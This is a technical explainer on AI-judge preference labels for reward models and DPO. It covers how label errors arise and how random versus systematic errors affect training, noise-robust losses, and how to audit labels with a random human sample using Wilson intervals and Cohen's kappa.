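# How to check AI-generated preference labels when people cannot review them all

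## Preference labels, AI judges and reward models

A preference label records which of two outputs is better. The outputs might be two answers to a question about a photograph, two pictures that an image generator drew from one description, or two videos of a robot arm attempting the same job. Developers collect these labels because they can't write a formula for most of what they want from an AI system, but almost anyone can look at two outputs and pick the better one. They use many thousands of labels to train a reward model, which gives any single output a numerical score. They then use the scores to train the AI system itself, called the policy. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

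The "human" in that name is often out of date, because in many recent datasets a large AI model, the AI judge, makes the comparisons. Developers prompt it with the task, the candidate outputs and some grading instructions, and it returns a verdict. A multimodal judge also takes images or video. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score four text answers to each of 63,967 instructions, which gave about 340,000 preference pairs. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to images and published some of the judge's mistakes along with the data.

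### Collecting and judging the pairs

Li and colleagues started with 82,400 instructions about roughly 67,000 images, including everyday photographs, documents and medical scans. For each instruction, they randomly chose at least four models from a pool of 12 vision-language models (models that read both images and text) to write answers. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, then judged the answers.

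Each query to GPT-4V contained the image, the instruction, four answers and a written rubric. GPT-4V scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the picture) and ethical considerations, with a short explanation of each score. The researchers averaged each answer's three scores. In each pair of answers, they marked the one with the higher average as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", and they discarded ties. Four answers make six pairs, so 82,400 instructions could yield about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has 399,400, and ties probably account for most of the difference.

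One of their examples is a photograph of cattle in a barn, with a question asking for the main objects. The first answer is a single sentence: a cow and a calf, standing in a barn. The second goes on for a long paragraph about two cows, hay, wooden bars and the tags on the cows' ears. The human annotators found no ear tags in the picture. GPT-4V scored the pair like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Visual faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
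|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: a cow and a calf | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |
| Long, with invented ear tags | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |

GPT-4V rated the long answer higher. Its explanation listed the ear tags among that answer's good details and marked the short answer down for mentioning a calf that, according to GPT-4V, was not there. Every human annotator preferred the short answer. The training run receives only the image, the question, the two answers, and the label that the long one is better.

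### From labels to a reward model and a policy

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, describe the usual way to build a multimodal reward model. Take a model that already reads images and text, remove the last part, which picks the next word, and attach a small "reward head" that outputs one number instead. Call that number r. To fit it to the labels one needs a rule that connects scores with choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

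P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

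Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the short cattle answer 2.0 and the long one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model puts an 82% probability on the short answer being preferred. If the label also favoured the short answer, the loss would be −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training would change little. But the label in the dataset favours the long answer, so the loss is −ln 0.18, about 1.70. The next update raises the score of the long answer, with its invented ear tags, and lowers the score of the short one. The loss is calculated the same way whether the label is wrong or corrects a mistake by the model, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that policy training then amplifies the errors.

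With the reward model in place, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The usual objective includes a brake:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy and π_ref a copy of the policy from before this training. The KL term measures how much π differs from π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

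Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the policy without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the objective above, the best possible policy π* satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression for r into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z(x) cancels, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its old copy:

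loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

DPO trains the policy to make the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training. Li and colleagues trained their chatbot, Silkie, this way. *SAIL* (2026) points out that developers typically collect the pairs in advance while the policy keeps changing, so the labels come to describe outputs that the policy no longer produces. DPO also removes one opportunity for checking, because it has no separate reward model whose scores someone could test before policy training begins.

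### Why people cannot read them all

GPT-4V's labels cost about $0.004 per sample, a sample being one instruction with its four answers. Li and colleagues put this at roughly 1/45 of the cost of human annotation. On those figures the whole dataset cost some $330 to label, against about $15,000 for people. (Their comparison table lists $0.50 per sample for an earlier dataset, which would make the human bill about $41,000.)

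A company could afford either sum, but the time is a bigger problem. At one minute a pair, one person would need more than 6,600 hours, or over three years of full-time work, to review all 399,400 pairs, and each pair would get only one opinion. More fundamentally, reviewing a label properly takes about as long as making it by hand, so a team that reviewed every label would save no time by using a judge.

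People have labelled sets of this size. *HPSv3* (2025) reports 798,000 human choices between images in HPDv2, and *PosterReward* (2026) reports 1.17 million annotated comparisons in HPDv2's successor. But choosing the nicer of two pictures is much quicker than checking a paragraph against a photograph or a worked answer against a diagram. *MM-RLHF*, a human-annotated dataset for models that read images and text, is smaller, with 120,000 pairs.

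AI-labelled datasets have kept growing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, assembled 929,000 multimodal pairs. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, labelled 337,000 of them. Another 133,000 came from human-labelled image comparisons, and the rest came from five existing datasets after automatic filtering and some relabelling. One of the five was VLFeedback, so reward models in 2026 may still be training on labels that GPT-4V gave in 2024 or earlier.

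Preference pairs can be built so that the correct label is known without a judge. For example, one can take a good caption, make it worse, and label the original as better. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model on such pairs with no human preference labels. However, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), citing several earlier studies, cautions that a reward model trained this way tends to learn the pattern of the edit and then does poorly on mistakes that arise naturally. Most large datasets still rely on people or models to judge real outputs.

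### What a correct label is

Checking a label requires knowing what it should be, and people in this field use "correct" to mean at least three different things.

The most literal standard counts a label as correct if people who look at the pair choose the same output. This is the natural standard for tone, style and beauty, but people often disagree about these. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotation responses express no real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

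One way to make the standard explicit is to state a criterion for each comparison and judge the label against it. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this for the test set in *Omni-Reward*, and they also allow ties. Even so, after removing items with invalid criteria, they had to discard another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Human labels are also not always independent of machines. For Seed1.5-VL, a vision-language model, annotators saw a reward model's ranking as guidance when they ranked answers.

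A label can also be correct because it matches a checkable fact. If a prompt asks for a poster with a certain slogan, a poster that spells the slogan correctly is better than one with a typo. *Z-Image* (2025) describes building training pairs on this principle. Facts about photographs can be checked too, once someone has written them down. In *Staying VIGILant* (2026), GPT-4o receives an image, a list of the objects really in it and one claim about the image. It returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the claim fits and names any invented object. Such a list would probably have exposed the ear tags.

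However, a label can match what people chose and still favour a factually wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists annotators' preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. When both answers are accurate, checking facts can't determine which is better, so the label has to rest on something else.

For robots, the correct label usually depends on the true state of the task. If two clips show an arm trying to put a cup in a drawer, the correct label favors the attempt that got further, however it looked on camera. A person might well prefer a smooth movement that leaves the cup outside. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can supply an exact reference label, while the judge has only the video. Robot labels often begin as scores rather than comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) discusses RoboReward, a system in which a vision-language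 model scores how far a robot got with its task. Anyone who wants preference pairs has to derive them from the scores, and these derived preferences can contradict direct comparisons of the same attempts.

### Where wrong labels come from

Sometimes the judge misreads the image. In an example from Li and colleagues, the question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One answer correctly places the clock on the right of the image, and the other says there is no such clock. GPT-4V did not detect the clock, so it gave the wrong answer full marks on all three aspects and the correct answer 1 out of 5 for visual faithfulness. All the human annotators disagreed with GPT-4V. Zhang and colleagues argue in *DT2IT-MRM* that a judge's verdict on other models' solutions is also unreliable if the judge cannot solve the problem itself, so they gave GPT-5.2 a reference answer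 with every question.

In other cases the judge reads the image well enough but applies the wrong criterion. GPT-4V gave the true clock answer 5 for helpfulness, even though its own explanation called that answer false. It gave the short cattle answer 1 for helpfulness because it judged that answer false too. It therefore counted factual error against helpfulness in one pair but not in the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency, and also that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers. A sharper image would not fix either problem. The researchers' own criteria can also go wrong. They chose to weight the three aspects equally, so an answer with 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness ties with one that has the reverse, and the pair is dropped from the data.

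Data processing can also corrupt labels that the judge got right. Judges tend to favour a position, so many teams show them each pair in both orders. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) explains that when the answers have been swapped, a verdict of "the first is better" must be assigned to the answer that was originally second. If a script swaps half of the pairs at random, queries the judge once per pair and omits this step, every verdict on a swapped pair is reversed. A judge that is right 90% of the time then yields labels that are right 50% of the time.

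Replies that the software cannot read are another source of error. A careless script might record "first" whenever it finds no verdict, and the labels would then show a position bias that the judge does not have. *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models* (2025) reports removing results with parsing errors before arriving at its 72,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues found two faults in the published evaluation of R1-Reward, a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The better answer always came first, and the code that extracted the verdicts failed on many samples because the model's responses had fallen into repetitive loops.

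Converting scores to pairs also involves choices that a reader of the finished dataset may not notice. In a widely used version of UltraFeedback, according to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the chosen answer is the one with the highest overall score and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. The label is therefore the same whether the rejected answer scored just below the chosen one or far below it. If the judge's raw replies were kept, processing faults can be repaired without querying the judge again.

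## What wrong labels do to training

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can produce very different reward models, depending on where the errors fall. One model can learn the right preferences, only more weakly, while the other learns some of them backwards.

### When errors fall at random

Let P be the probability that a correct label favours output A over output B. P is below 1 if people disagree about the pair, or if A and B stand for two kinds of output and A's kind wins only most of the time. Suppose the judge reverses each correct label with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. A recorded label favours A if the correct label did and the judge kept it, or if the correct label favoured B and the judge reversed it:

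observed preference for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that reproduces a preference p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Correct labels would give a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the noisy ones give ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The gap is roughly half as large, but A still scores higher. Every pair keeps its correct order as long as ε is below one half. At one half the labels are random, and above it the order reverses.

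*ROPO* (2024) proves the equivalent result for DPO, that random errors move the trained policy's preference by 2ε·|P − ½|. That is 0.16 in the example and zero for a toss-up, so clear preferences weaken the most. With 20% errors, no observed preference can exceed 0.8, so the reward gap fitted to any one pair can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and a disastrous answer looks only somewhat worse than a good one. The policy also moves less, because under the KL-penalised objective a reward gap g multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(g/β). With β = 1, the true gap in the example multiplies them by 9 and the shrunken gap by about 2.8.

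A weaker signal also takes more labels to detect. For a close pair, P = ½ + δ with δ small, so the observed preference is ½ + (1 − 2ε)δ. The share of n labels that favour A has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For A's lead to reach two standard errors, n must be about 1 / [(1 − 2ε)²δ²]. Errors therefore multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². If P is 0.55, establishing that A is better takes about 400 labels with no errors, about 1,100 with 20% errors, and 10,000 with 40%. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so in practice these would be labels on many pairs that differ in the same way.

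| Error rate ε | Observed preference if P = 0.9 | Learned reward gap | Labels needed for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same multiplier from a bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one.

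### When errors follow a feature

Suppose a judge is biased toward long answers. Short, accurate answers are better than long ones in 70% of comparisons, but the judge reverses 40% of those wins and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, and its labels favor short answers only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers. If the errors were random at the same 28% rate, the labels would favor short answers 0.28 + 0.44 × 0.7 = 58.8% of the time, and the reward model would still learn the correct preference.

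A much more accurate judge than this one could also reverse the preference. When all the errors go against the true favourite, they reverse the preference as soon as their share of the labels exceeds P − ½. That threshold is 20% for a 70–30 preference but only 5% for a 55–45 preference, and most people would be happy to see a 5% error rate in a dataset. The error rate can also be much higher in one part of the data than it is overall. If 5% of all labels are wrong and the errors are all in one tenth of the data, half of the labels in that tenth are wrong.

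Some systematic errors do much less damage, though. A judge that is always right when the first output is better, but wrong half the time when the second is better, has a severe position bias. But if the order of the outputs is random, the bias helps each kind of output as often as it hurts it. The observed preference is 0.25 + 0.5P, the same as with random errors at 25%. Errors on near-ties also do little harm, because it matters little which of two almost equal outputs gets the higher score. So the overall error rate alone doesn't measure how much harm the errors do.

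### Experiments with random flips

Researchers test the effect of wrong labels by deliberately reversing some of the labels in a dataset and training on it. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, did this with DPO and two related methods, flipping labels at random at rates from 0 to 50%. They first trained a simple linear model to separate two clusters of artificial data points in 512 dimensions, where the clusters had opposite preferences. The model stayed accurate on new, correctly labelled points at higher flip rates when the clusters were tighter and when there were more training points.

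They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on two sets of statements about AI behaviour. The first set was about willingness to make "acausal trades", and the second was about the desire to remove safety precautions. The model's average internal representations of the two classes were 18.3 apart in the first set and 5.1 apart in the second. Accuracy on the first set held up at much higher flip rates, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall in an almost straight line towards chance.

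Im and Li also remark that their theorem should still apply if each label has its own chance of being wrong, with the average chance in place of ε. This holds only if the error rates are unrelated to what the model is supposed to learn. If all the errors fell on one of two equal clusters, for example, an average error rate of 28% would mean that 56% of the labels in that cluster were wrong, and a model would learn the opposite of the correct preferences there.

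Moderate random noise does moderate damage to reward models trained on text. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that the average score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 0.843 with the original training labels to 0.757 when half of them were replaced with arbitrary ones. About half of the arbitrary labels would be right by chance, so the added error rate is closer to 25% than 50%. Scores in the safety category barely changed at some noise levels, perhaps because those preferences are more clear-cut.

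*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong labels affect the answers a reward model picks. A chatbot wrote 20 answers, the reward model picked one, and GPT-5 compared it with the chatbot's default answer. With Llama-3.2-3B and a dataset of summaries, the picked answer won 79.4% of the time with the original labels, 76.4% with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and 69.1% with 40% flipped. With a smaller model, Qwen-3-1.7B, and the dialogue dataset HH, the figures were 63.4%, 55.5% and 43.9%. At 43.9%, it would have been better to use the default answer than the reward model's pick.

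Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels shouldn't reverse the learned preferences, but these datasets were already noisy. Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of HH's labels are wrong. Flipping 40% of the labels in such a dataset at random raises the error rate to about 45%, and at that rate learning close pairs takes 100 times as many labels as it would with no errors.

### Random flips in images and video

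The results for images are worse than I would have guessed from the dataset's size.

 

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, trained two image generators with DPO on Pick-a-Pic, a set of 959,000 human choices between images, and flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random. They scored the resulting images with ImageReward, a reward model also trained on human choices. For the older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the original labels raised the score from −0.15 to 0.16. The score reached 0.05 with 10% of labels flipped, 0.00 with 20%, and −0.05 with 30%. Flipping 20% of the labels therefore removed about half of the benefit of training for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it removed a little under half for the newer SDXL.

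The shrunken gap is a more likely cause of this than a shortage of labels, because it weakens the push on the policy however many labels there are. By the formula, 959,000 labels with 10% random errors are worth about 614,000 correct ones, which is still a lot.

In other experiments, wrong labels did less harm. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trains image generators by reinforcement learning on pairwise comparisons. Independently flipping 10% of the outcomes during training caused only a small drop in performance, and the method still beat alternatives that score images one at a time.

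*DenseDPO* (2025) covers video. Its researchers had people compare pairs of clips one second at a time, then trained a video generator on altered versions of the labels. An automatic scorer, VisionReward, rated the results:

| Labels used | Match to the prompt | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| 20% flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 |
| 40% flipped | 0.782 | 0.250 |
| Half as many | 0.806 | 0.305 |
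| Twice as many | 0.882 | 0.395 |

Flipping 20% of the labels did less harm than throwing half of them away. The formula predicts the opposite for close pairs, where flipping 20% should do as much harm as throwing away 64%. Perhaps many of the pairs weren't close. Flipping 40% of the labels removed most of the gain in visual quality over the untrained generator, which scored 0.192.

### Flips that depend on the pair

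*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared random label flips with several kinds of systematic ones. In its main tasks, three simulated bodies (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) learn to walk or run. A script compared short stretches of movement using the simulator's true reward, so every label was correct until the researchers flipped it. They flipped 10 to 40% of the labels and trained with RIME, a method designed to detect and repair random errors.

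Some of the flips targeted pairs with similar movements. Others targeted pairs to which the current reward model gave nearly equal scores, and "hybrid" flips combined the two criteria. The average returns for HalfCheetah over five runs, where higher is better, were:

| Pairs flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
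| Nearly equal scores | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Hybrid of the two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

With 40% of labels flipped at random, a body could still learn to run to some extent, but with two of the systematic kinds of flips it learned nothing. Walker often showed the reverse. With 40% of labels flipped, it scored 360 when the errors fell on similar movements and only 120 when they were random. The runs varied a lot, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Across the three bodies, systematic flips did more harm than random ones in 83% of comparisons at the 10% rate.

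The same researchers then replaced the script with real judges, three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The judges compared images from two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm. For each judge, they also trained on labels with random errors at that judge's error rate.

| Task | Judge size | Error rate | Return with judge's errors | Return with random errors |
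|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest judge was wrong on 46% of the pole comparisons, yet its labels trained a far better policy than labels with random errors did. Li, Kethireddy and Das explain that most of its mistakes were on nearly identical images, so the reward model still learned to penalise a falling pole. The 32B judge had an error rate of only 7%, but its errors did more harm than random ones. The larger judges had only one training run each, and no policy solved the football task, so these comparisons are suggestive at best. They do show that a judge with a high error rate can still be useful.

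### Does more data solve the problem?

More data largely makes up for the information lost to random errors. In *DenseDPO*, for example, OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the human labels on 70% of one-second segments and labeled 5.5 times as many videos as people had. Training on o3's labels gave a visual quality score of 0.368, compared with 0.376 for human labels, and a prompt-match score of 0.842, compared with 0.863. By the formula, making up for random errors at 30% takes 6.25 times as many labels, so scores slightly below the human ones are about what we should expect from 5.5 times as many. The close match is partly luck, since o3's errors were surely not all random.

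Even when errors are random, extra labels only measure the observed preference more precisely. They don't raise the gap from 1.05 back to 2.2. In the length example, more labels from the same judge would only make it more certain that short answers win 42% of the time.

*DenseDPO* also documents a bias of this second type in human labels. Video generators tend to distort limbs when there is a lot of movement, so people comparing two unrelated clips often chose the cleaner one with less movement. Ordinary DPO on these choices improved visual quality, but on one set of prompts it cut a measure of movement from 83.7 to 72.6. Collecting more labels would not have fixed this, because the labels accurately recorded what people preferred. *DenseDPO* instead generated both clips in each pair from the same real video, so that they moved alike. Training on these pairs with segment-by-segment labels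 kept the movement score at 84.7.

### Noise-robust losses

A noise-robust loss changes the training objective so that wrong labels have less influence. The most direct way is to run the noise formula backwards:

estimated P = (observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, an observed preference of 0.74 corresponds to a true preference of 0.9. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues build this correction into DPO. They multiply each label's ordinary loss by 1 − ε, subtract ε times the loss for the reversed label, and divide the result by 1 − 2ε. On average over random flips, this equals the loss on correct labels.

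Researchers tested a version of DPO that corrects for wrong labels by training a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them at random. Ordinary DPO ended with an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean data. The corrected version reached 0.99 despite the flips. The conditions were ideal for it because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. The theory also requires a flip rate below one half and a starting policy whose outputs are varied enough to cover the relevant features.

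Wang and colleagues' loss requires only an upper limit on the flip rate, rather than the exact rate. The rate can vary between pairs but must stay below one half for each. In the summary experiment with 40% flips, their reward model's picks won 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the ordinary loss. The method assumes that each pair has a definite winner. Where people genuinely split 70–30, a limit of 40% makes the loss treat the minority's choices as errors and push the reward model's preference towards certainty.

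Some losses can also handle position bias, which can make one of the two possible labels wrong more often than the other. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that the best reward model stays the same despite unequal error rates if the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant. Its example uses error rates of 0 and 50%.

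Errors that depend on content are much harder. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used a formula based on features such as answer length to choose which labels to flip, then trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on UltraFeedback. These were its accuracies on unaltered test pairs:

| Training method | No added flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% |
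| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 70.1% | 47.7% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 54.1% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 70.8% |

Two losses designed for random noise ended up near chance, as did ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues did far better by training a second, small model to estimate the chance that each pair's label was flipped. Their flips were concentrated in certain pairs, where the error rate was well above one half, so the second model could learn to reverse those labels. But it used the same kind of formula that had produced the flips, though with fewer features, which is an advantage nobody has with real data. Its input also includes the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer, so it can't represent a judge that flips the label only when the shorter answer is better.

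A robust loss can even do worse than an ordinary one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to length to create a preference for shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the model could easily reverse, declined more gradually. But its win rate on a standard chatbot test still fell from 35.7% to 27.8% when 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback were flipped at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das also found that RIME often did worse than methods with no defence against noise. On HalfCheetah, it came first in only 6% of cases.

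The length example shows how a correction can make an estimate worse. Suppose the developers learn that exactly 28% of the labels are wrong and apply the correction with ε = 0.28. The observed 0.42 becomes (0.42 − 0.28) / 0.44, or about 0.32, which is further from the true value of 0.70. A judge that made no errors would also record 0.42 if short answers really won 42% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to obtain reference labels for at least some of the pairs.

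## Human audits of a random sample

The most direct way to get reference labels is to have people relabel some of the pairs. If a team picks those pairs at random, the AI judge's agreement with people on the sample estimates its agreement with people on the whole dataset. Checking the labels most likely to be wrong finds more errors per hour, but the error rate among those labels is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

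### Running an audit

The sample should come from the finished dataset, so that the audit also catches labels that a script reversed after the judge got them right. Annotators should see what the judge saw, including the same instructions, with the two answers in random order. They should not see the judge's label or anything that hints at it, such as which model wrote which answer. At least two people should label every pair independently, because the judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

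*Devils in Question Relay* (2026) follows most of this procedure. Its researchers had GPT-4.1 score captions of audio and video clips. Annotators then compared pairs of captions without seeing the scores or knowing which method had produced each caption. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 89% of the audio pairs and 87% of the video pairs, and with each other on 93% and 90%. The agreement between annotators is needed to interpret their agreement with GPT-4.1. Since they disagreed with each other on 7% of the audio pairs, their 11% disagreement with GPT-4.1 should not all be counted as the model's error.

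The sample also has to include every kind of verdict. In one audit in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), people gave top marks to all 13 visual items that the automatic evaluator had accepted. As the paper points out, this does not show how many good items the evaluator rejected.

The result needs an interval. For agreement p on n pairs, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

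Unlike the simpler textbook interval, this one doesn't shrink to zero width when a small sample shows perfect agreement. The table below gives the intervals for an observed agreement of 76%. The last column assumes three annotators who each spend a minute on a pair.

| Pairs audited | 95% interval | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63–86% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 70–81% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 73–79% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 75–77% | 250 |

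A random sample of 200 pairs is about as informative about 400,000 labels as about 10,000, because the standard formula for the margin of error doesn't include the size of the dataset. This is why audits are practical for large datasets.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is easy to understand, but two people who toss coins will agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

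κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement rate. C is the agreement rate expected if each labeller kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

For preference pairs in random order with no ties, chance agreement C is about ½ and kappa is 2A − 1, so 76% agreement (A) corresponds to a kappa of 0.52. Kappa is more useful when one verdict is much more common than the others. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a judge that marked answers as correct or incorrect matched 99.5% of 200 manual labels, with a kappa of 0.960. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a judge doing similar work matched 98.3% of 348 labels, but its kappa was slightly higher, at 0.966. The second sample contained equal numbers of answers that the judge had marked correct and incorrect, so chance agreement was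 about 50%. The first sample's figures imply that chance agreement was about 87%, and that a judge that gave every answer the more common label would have been right about 93% of the time.

A low kappa between people doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. If every pair split the population 70–30, two random people would agree 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. Kappa would be only 0.16, even though every pair had a clear favourite. *Aligned Machine* (2026), which collected human judgements of similarity between texts and images, found a similar pattern. A majority of annotators made the same choice on 75.7% of pairs and all of them did on 28.8%, but agreement beyond chance was modest.

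Individual annotators also differ a lot. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people who had or were working towards advanced degrees chose which of two images better matched a description. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.405 to 0.874. Using only two of them could have made the task seem either clear-cut or quite ambiguous, depending on which two were chosen.

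Audits also need a rule for ties. *Devils in Question Relay* counts a tie from only one side as a disagreement. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two annotators judged 350 pairs of images and agreed on 247. The paper then keeps only the 74 agreed pairs where its main judge also separated the two images. The judge matched people on 61 of those (82.4%, with an interval from 72% to 89%). This figure fairly describes the clear cases, but it leaves out almost four fifths of the pairs.

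### The VLFeedback audit

Li and colleagues audited GPT-4V's labels on 200 random comparisons from VLFeedback and another 200 from its red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers. Six volunteers, in two groups, compared the overall quality of the answers using the same guide as GPT-4V. On the general sample, people agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time, and equally often with each other. On the red-teaming sample, they agreed with GPT-4V 71% of the time and with each other 69% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V is a reliable proxy for human annotators.

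The Wilson interval for 76% of 200 pairs runs from about 70% to 81%. For 71% it runs from 64% to 77%, so the apparent drop on red-teaming prompts could be due to chance, and so could GPT-4V's two-point lead over people. (Averaging over several annotators would make these intervals slightly narrower.)

It would be wrong to conclude that 24% of the labels are wrong, because people make mistakes too. Suppose every pair has a correct label, which the judge finds with probability a and a person with probability h, and that their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

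A = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h), which rearranges to 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2h − 1)

If two equally accurate people agree 76% of the time, the accuracy h of each satisfies (2h − 1)² = 0.52, so h is about 0.86. GPT-4V also agrees with people 76% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is about 86% too. On the red-teaming prompts, people would be right 81% of the time and GPT-4V 84%.

That is much better than 76%, but it is uncertain. Even if human accuracy is exactly 86%, the interval for agreement allows a judge accuracy anywhere from 77% to 93%. If the errors were random, establishing a close preference would take about 3.4 times as many labels at 77% accuracy as it would with error-free labels, and about 1.3 times as many at 93%.

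The bigger problem is assuming that errors are independent. Some pairs are hard for everyone, and people share some of the judge's biases. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, people and the judge always choose a fluent wrong answer, and that errors in the rest are independent. If overall agreement is 76%, agreement on the rest must be 70%, which corresponds to 82% accuracy on those pairs. Overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.82, or about 65%. An audit of this dataset would report 76% and 76%, the same figures that Li and colleagues reported.

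There is much less room for the true figure to be above 86%. Whenever a person and the judge disagree, one of them is wrong, so their error rates total at least 24% and their average accuracy is at most 88%.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example of a preference that people and LLM judges share. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, the correlation between length and human score was 0.79. Correcting a judge for its preference for length made it worse at finding the summaries that people had rated highest. The longer summaries may have been better, but if people were simply impressed by length, an audit against their scores would not reveal that bias.

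### Audits of other judges

Two other audits from 2024 found less agreement on video and audio. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 10 annotators compare 100 pairs from each of eight subtasks. Agreement was 73.2% for text answers to text prompts, 63.2% for generated images, 60.8% for generated video and 58.7% for generated audio. Adding written critiques and suggested improvements to the annotation process raised agreement to 65.8% for video and 64.3% for audio.

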